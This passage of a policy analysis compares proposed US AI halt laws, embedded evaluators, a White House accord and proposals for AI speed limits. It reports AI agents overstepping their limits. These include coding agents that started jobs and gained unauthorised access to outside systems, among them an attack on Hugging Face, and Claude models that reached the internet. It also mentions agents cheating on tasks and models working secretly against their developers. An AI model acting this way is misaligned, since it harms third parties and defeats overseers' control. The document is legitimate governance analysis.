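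### Time limits and courts

The FRONTIER Act would meet more of the nine conditions for a justified halt than the June export order did. The secretary would have to state what danger the order addresses, what would end it, and any repair that could remove the danger. A developer could apply for the order to be lifted and get an answer within 14 days. The government would have to show its evidence and prove its case at a hearing.

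But the Commerce Department would hold that hearing, and the secretary could choose the officer who conducts it. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, unless the developer claimed that the law was unconstitutional. The June restrictions lasted eighteen days, and under the FRONTIER Act a halt of that length could begin and end without any judge considering whether the evidence supported it. The Kill Switch Act offers far less protection inside the department, but the developer could ask the D.C. Circuit on the first day to review the order.

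The FRONTIER Act would also be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could sue over any other order made on that ground. The Commerce Department might still avoid this limit by giving a different reason. Its June letter relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, and a future secretary could argue that the limit does not cover that kind of risk.

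Both fines are large enough to affect a developer's decision. A firm that expected to gain $80 million by ignoring an order would lose that much in four days at the Kill Switch Act's maximum rate, or in eight days for a single continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act. A gain of several billion dollars could still outweigh months of fines. In that case, the stronger deterrent is the FRONTIER Act's prison sentence of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully violates an order, which executives cannot pass on to shareholders.

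### Licensed verifiers and state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also have the Commerce Department license private verifiers to examine the largest developers. A developer would need one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

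A verifier could not stop anything itself, but it would examine the firm continuously, and the secretary could give binding orders. Together they would do roughly what Rosenbacke and colleagues want from a supervisor. The arrangement still lacks some of the middle steps in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. A developer must explain how it will respond to the verifier's recommendations, but no clause directly obliges it to follow them, though later regulations might. If it refuses, the next federal measure against the model may have to wait until the danger is catastrophic and imminent.

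In return for these federal duties, the Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly cover these subjects. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the reporting and verification rules.

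This is a fairer exchange than earlier attempts to remove state laws and put little in their place, because the Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, annual audits for large developers and published safety frameworks. However, it does not restore the state rules if a court later strikes down the federal ones. It also does not protect whistleblowers, a serious omission because the first people to notice a problem may be engineers far from the executives.

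### A case without known harm

Suppose a developer large enough to be covered by every part of both bills finds that its internal coding agents have been opening files and starting jobs without permission. The developer knows of no damage, and nobody can yet explain why the agents did it. This hypothetical case resembles what OpenAI's staff saw in late May.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would probably have to report to Commerce within 72 hours, because "loss of control" of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if it harms nobody. The bill does not define the phrase, so the developer might argue that agents it could still switch off were never out of control. The under secretary could order an extra assessment by a verifier, but the secretary could not halt or restrict the agents without reason to believe that they threatened mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Whether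 they posed such a threat would depend on which systems they could reach. Agents confined to a test copy of the company's code would be very unlikely to meet that standard, but agents with access to a power company's control systems might.

The Kill Switch Act gives the developer 15 days to report, but the government could intervene at an earlier stage of the danger. If the agents were pursuing a goal that nobody intended, the secretary could order the company to slow or suspend them without evidence of a coming catastrophe. If they had only misunderstood their permissions, the order might have no legal basis. The developer would not have to report the same conduct if it occurred during a structured test.

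As in the earlier calculation, the sensible response to such doubt would be a short pause to find out what happened. The FRONTIER Act would probably not let the secretary order one in this case. The Kill Switch Act might, but its orders have no time limit, so a pause meant to be short could last much longer.

Either bill could also fail if information doesn't reach the right people within a company, as happened at OpenAI. In May a team there knew about the message board, but the people who led the July response did not. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when "a frontier developer learns facts" that point to an incident, and the Kill Switch Act's 15 days start when the firm "becomes aware". Neither bill specifies whether an engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. If it does not, a company has a reason to keep bad news from its executives.

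### Proposals from the companies and from Perez

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed a role for government. Anthropic's framework would let the government block an unsafe release. OpenAI's would have an evaluator test models but leave the release decision to the developer. Anthropic's plan at least gives someone else the authority to act on a bad result. But a power limited to releases would not have covered the July incident, because the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. This makes the FRONTIER Act's explicit coverage of development and internal use one of its best features.

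Perez proposes requiring developers to keep several working means of stopping a system. He had surveyed existing laws and found none that provided for stopping an agent at several points at once. The July incident shows why this matters. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers but could not stop them from running at OpenAI. OpenAI could stop the runs but did not know that it needed to. The Kill Switch Act comes closest to Perez's proposal because it requires separate means of stopping a model, cutting off its users and suspending particular accounts. However, one company would control all of them, so they might all go unused if it missed the danger.

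A duty to maintain the means of stopping also has the advantage of not depending on who holds office. It would give a board, a court or a security engineer a working way to stop when they decide to use it. It does not settle which of them may decide, so it complements a power to halt but cannot replace one.

### Objections to a federal halt power

Both bills would give the power to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, and critics can cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as evidence of how it might be used. Supporters can reply that officials already halt models under laws written for other purposes. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. This reply suits the FRONTIER Act better than Lieu's own Kill Switch Act, because the FRONTIER Act would restrict the older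 powers while creating a new one. The Kill Switch Act would leave the older powers in place and add another with fewer safeguards. Prompt court review of provisional orders would make the FRONTIER Act much harder to abuse.

Foreign governments have a related worry, because their citizens and companies depend on American models but have no say in whether Washington switches those models off. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The Kill Switch Act would require a firm to notify users of an order as far as practicable, which would help them prepare but give them no right to object.

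An agency also needs to understand what it is halting. The Kill Switch Act gives the job to Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, which mainly defends networks, whereas Commerce already has a centre that tests frontier models. But the FRONTIER Act appropriates no money for its new under secretary there and grants no power to subpoena documents. Homeland Security would be able to issue subpoenas and carry out on-site inspections. Licensed verifiers could supply some of the expertise Commerce lacks, as long as they stayed independent of the firms that hire them. The FRONTIER Act requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual GAO report on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. Experience in banking suggests that expertise is not enough, since supervisors recognised many failing banks long before they acted.

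The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could weaken the United States against foreign competitors, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, answers that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust systems that their makers can control. The strength of both arguments depends on the halt. If a rival abroad will release an equally dangerous model next month, a long ban on one American release may prevent little harm. But when a developer's agents are attacking other companies, letting them continue does not make the country more competitive, and halting them prevents harm regardless of what foreign laboratories do.

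The triggers in both bills are also vague. Models often pursue goals that nobody intended, and a coding agent that cheats on a minor task might technically trigger the Kill Switch Act. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but the developer would still have to report the event. The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent" only as "present or impending". Its drafters can fairly say that nobody could have listed the events of July in advance, and that a precise trigger would miss the next unforeseen event. To compensate, the bill requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the secretary has published assessment methods, which nothing requires the secretary to do. A duty to publish them would give developers a better idea of what would justify an order, without fixing the threshold in statute.

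### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reported that Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass his bill that year. PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed it in committee later that month. The FRONTIER Act also went to committee when it was introduced, and there has been no sign of a vote on either bill since. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. If they lapse, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which will have Democratic majorities in both chambers.

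## Evaluators, voluntary commitments and speed limits, September–December 2026

While the July bills waited in committee, AI companies began to offer outsiders more access than American law required. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and argued that the whole industry should slow down. Six companies signed a safety accord at the White House later that month. At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law that would limit how quickly AI could help build better AI. Of the three measures, only the proposed law would give anyone outside a company the power to stop it.

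### The September essay

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he estimated that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

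He also admitted to similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it eventually found four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, letting the evaluators in. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need the US government to waive antitrust law before they could hold these talks. In the third, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

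Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. The two governments that mattered most were hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Admitting evaluators was therefore the only part of the plan the companies could start on their own.

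### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. This lets them check whether the company keeps its safety promises, which is hard to do by testing a finished model from outside.

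Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose more than its evaluation fee if it offends Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

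Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrow kinds of information, but METR may publicly object without revealing what was removed.

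Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit, is in that tier. It is reviewing the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

The terms might easily have been worse. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, mainly to protect trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter demanding that evaluators have broad access, control over their own findings and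 protection from retaliation.

If METR found that a training run was dangerous, it could tell Anthropic's staff and then the public. Anthropic could still finish the run. Publication may put some pressure on Anthropic, since customers, investors and state attorneys general would learn of the danger, but they would need time to respond.

The best argument for embedded evaluators is that information often fails to reach the right people. An evaluator who could talk to every team at OpenAI might have connected the agents' message board, which one team saw in May, with the outage in July. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what the company understands about its systems and what its evaluators understand.

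### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, each with a limited task. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

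Apollo's contract leaves OpenAI with considerable control over what Apollo publishes, though not a veto. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the information was.

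Mowshowitz welcomes the work but does not think it fulfils Altman's promise of employee-like access. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled seeing outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access that Altman had supposedly already granted. OpenAI can fairly answer that these are pilots and that it plans broader assessments in 2027. But an evaluator confined to one training run would probably not have found the message board either.

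### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence in general. The companies promised four layers of control, which Kumari describes one by one in *US AI accord*. On 3 December the White House announced dates for these layers, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

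| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from entering other systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
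| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from both and make sure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he also described the approach as "self-policing". The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe how to test. The companies promise to fix the problems they find, but the accord does not specify when a problem is bad enough to stop a training run, or what happens to a company that ignores its auditor.

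The accord's supporters can point out that it could be adopted quickly, without an act of Congress, and that it commits Meta and SpaceX, whose founders face few internal checks, to the same four layers as the other signatories. It may also have an indirect legal effect, because a company that falsely claimed to be keeping its promises might face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

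The promises are nevertheless easy to satisfy on paper. OpenAI presents its four pilots as meeting the accord, so a company can apparently comply by hiring an evaluator and narrowly limiting what it examines. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has the votes to replace the directors who would sit on the board committee.

### What a supervisor would need

*Who Can Say No?*, which Rosenbacke and colleagues published in October, argues that an embedded evaluator is not enough. They want every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

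An adequate answer must include a named person responsible for the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never tested its stop can still meet the last requirement by saying so. The number could be how many decisions the company changed after someone challenged them, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more informative than how many times it stopped.

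OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, has a named chair and powers that date from October 2025, but outsiders do not know how many decisions it has changed or whether it has ever held up a release. An answer that relied on the committee would therefore fail the last two tests, even if the committee does good work in private.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outside supervisor modelled on bank supervision. It would need independent pay, so that the company could not punish it by withholding money. It would also need a process for raising concerns with a named senior person, then the board and then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Finally, it would need the authority to stop three actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting agents work outside a closed test environment.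 The person holding this authority would not report to the chief executive.

METR already has independent pay for its work at Anthropic, but not the ladder or the power to order a stop. The third item on the list is less helpful than it looks, because nobody at OpenAI decided in July to let the agents out, so a supervisor would have had no decision to refuse. The supervisor could have ended the tests after discovering the escape, but discovering it would have required good monitoring.

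The third question leads to a proposal for two published clocks, one for how long a developer takes to build a new generation of models and the other for how long an independent team takes to complete a review defined beforehand. Suppose a developer finishes a generation every four months and a single team needs six months to review each finished generation. After two years the developer has built six generations and the team has reviewed three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". They propose that the developer commit in advance to what reviewers must finish before the next important step. They do not treat any particular ratio of review time to build time as dangerous, because the length of a review does not determine its quality.

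A company could publish its answers and clocks next week without anyone's agreement. A contract would then give the supervisor the power to order a stop, and a law would follow, because a company facing a costly stop might withdraw from the contract. The stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not have to halt alone.

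Rosenbacke and colleagues present no evidence that this design works for AI. They support it with governance theory and a list of fifty older checks, from football referees to quarantine, but acknowledge that the theory does not establish that the measures will succeed. The list can't establish that either, because a collection of well-known institutions does not show how often similar ones failed. Several of the examples did fail, including the auditor that signed Enron's accounts. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, an interest they disclose.

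### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, moved from voluntary access to legal compulsion. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises his five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent bodies would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
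- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A powerful new model would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before helping to build a more advanced successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The first principle would cover models that a company never releases. The last would put into law something like the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. A law that bound all American developers would largely remove Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least within the United States.

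Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Suppose a developer must wait w days before one generation may help build the next, and building the next then takes b days. If each generation depends on help from the one before, the developer can complete at most 365/(w + b) generations a year. The table applies this formula to two hypothetical building times.

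| Building time | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 a year | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 days | 18.3 a year | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

The wait therefore matters most when AI has made the rest of the work very fast. Even if building each generation took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four a year. The limit is weaker in practice, because a developer could keep using older models to help with its work during the wait, and might divide a large advance into several small ones that each fell below the legal trigger.

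A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has understood the model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait. The completion rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose deals with this more directly, since the next step could begin only when the review was finished. However, a developer would have less idea how long the review might take.

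Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself, under which it must wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to work on future models, except for safety research. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

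The delay goes further than Amodei's September offer to slow down, which depended on other companies. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length, will judge the results and can resume at any time. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Anthropic's decision does not affect them.

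Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Amodei's outline would mostly leave states free to pass stricter rules, and it would not protect a company from lawsuits merely for obeying the law. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that the required risk assessments would bind an unwilling company. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and a separate policy of its own, and he fears that any developer could meet the legal requirements with a report that revealed little.

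### The case for a ban

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress.

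The best argument for a ban is that a speed limit only delays the development of systems much more capable than people. If nobody knows how to control such a system, a delay of some months helps only if someone works out how in that time. Evan Hubinger had already said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for this. A ban also would not depend on the developer's own estimate of when its safeguards were good enough.

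Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not do so safely. His concern about foreign competitors is serious, because an American ban would not bind a Chinese laboratory. It is a weaker objection to a ban that all the leading countries verifiably accepted, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not say whether he would want one. Mowshowitz also says Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how it would recognise that it could not.

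A ban is also hard to define. Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. If lawmakers list traits that today's models share, they halt much harmless work, and if they wait for clear evidence of superintelligence, the ban may come too late. Casar's narrower proposal avoids some of this difficulty by forbidding an activity instead of a level of ability. But AI already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so the law would still have to state how much AI help is too much.

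### The statement against Anthropic

Some critics thought Anthropic was the wrong company to propose the rules. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026).

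Anthropic argues that it can improve the industry only by competing in it, which it calls a race to the top. Its best recent example is that Altman promised evaluators the same access within days of Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz replies that by competing so hard Anthropic also pushes its rivals towards superintelligence, and that a company in second place could still set a good example. OpenAI's pilots are narrower, which suggests that rivals may be readier to promise the same access than to provide it.

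Financial pressure makes the charge harder to dismiss. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of which it cannot cancel. A company with such commitments has a strong reason to keep training and selling models, whatever its leaders believe. The article urged Congress to create a licensing system before the shares went on sale. It argues that the law normally limits shareholders' losses because insurance or compensation can cover the harm a company does, but nobody could compensate the victims of an existential disaster.

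### Capture, and who checks the officials

Other critics think the outline would help Anthropic too much. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) makes this argument about the September plan at more length, saying that large companies can afford compliance costs that would hurt a new competitor and have more influence over common standards. It also notes that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, and that GPT-2 did little harm.

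The worry about standards has some support in the state AI laws, which mostly mirror industry practice. But the waiting period would most restrict the developer with the strongest model, and a challenger could use the time to catch up. Audits and risk assessments are more likely to favour incumbents, because a newcomer would have to start paying for them just as it became a serious rival. The GPT-2 example is a good reason to demand evidence for each new warning, but it gives little reason to dismiss the break-in at Hugging Face, which actually happened.

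Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raised the hardest objection when he complained that Amodei devoted pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department illustrate the danger.

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that there is "no last checker, only the next one", a problem close to Hobbes's regress of judges. They propose rules to contain it. A supervisor could impose only a short emergency stop, only a separate body could extend it, and the company could appeal quickly. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, since a regulator can fail the public by doing nothing.

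If a statute set the waiting period at 90 days for every model above a published threshold, no official would choose which company had to wait. This would prevent a secretary with a grudge from singling one out, which an emergency order would allow. Officials would have discretion mostly over extensions. An agency that could extend the wait repeatedly, without giving reasons or facing a court, would have much the same power over a developer as Howard Lutnick had in June.
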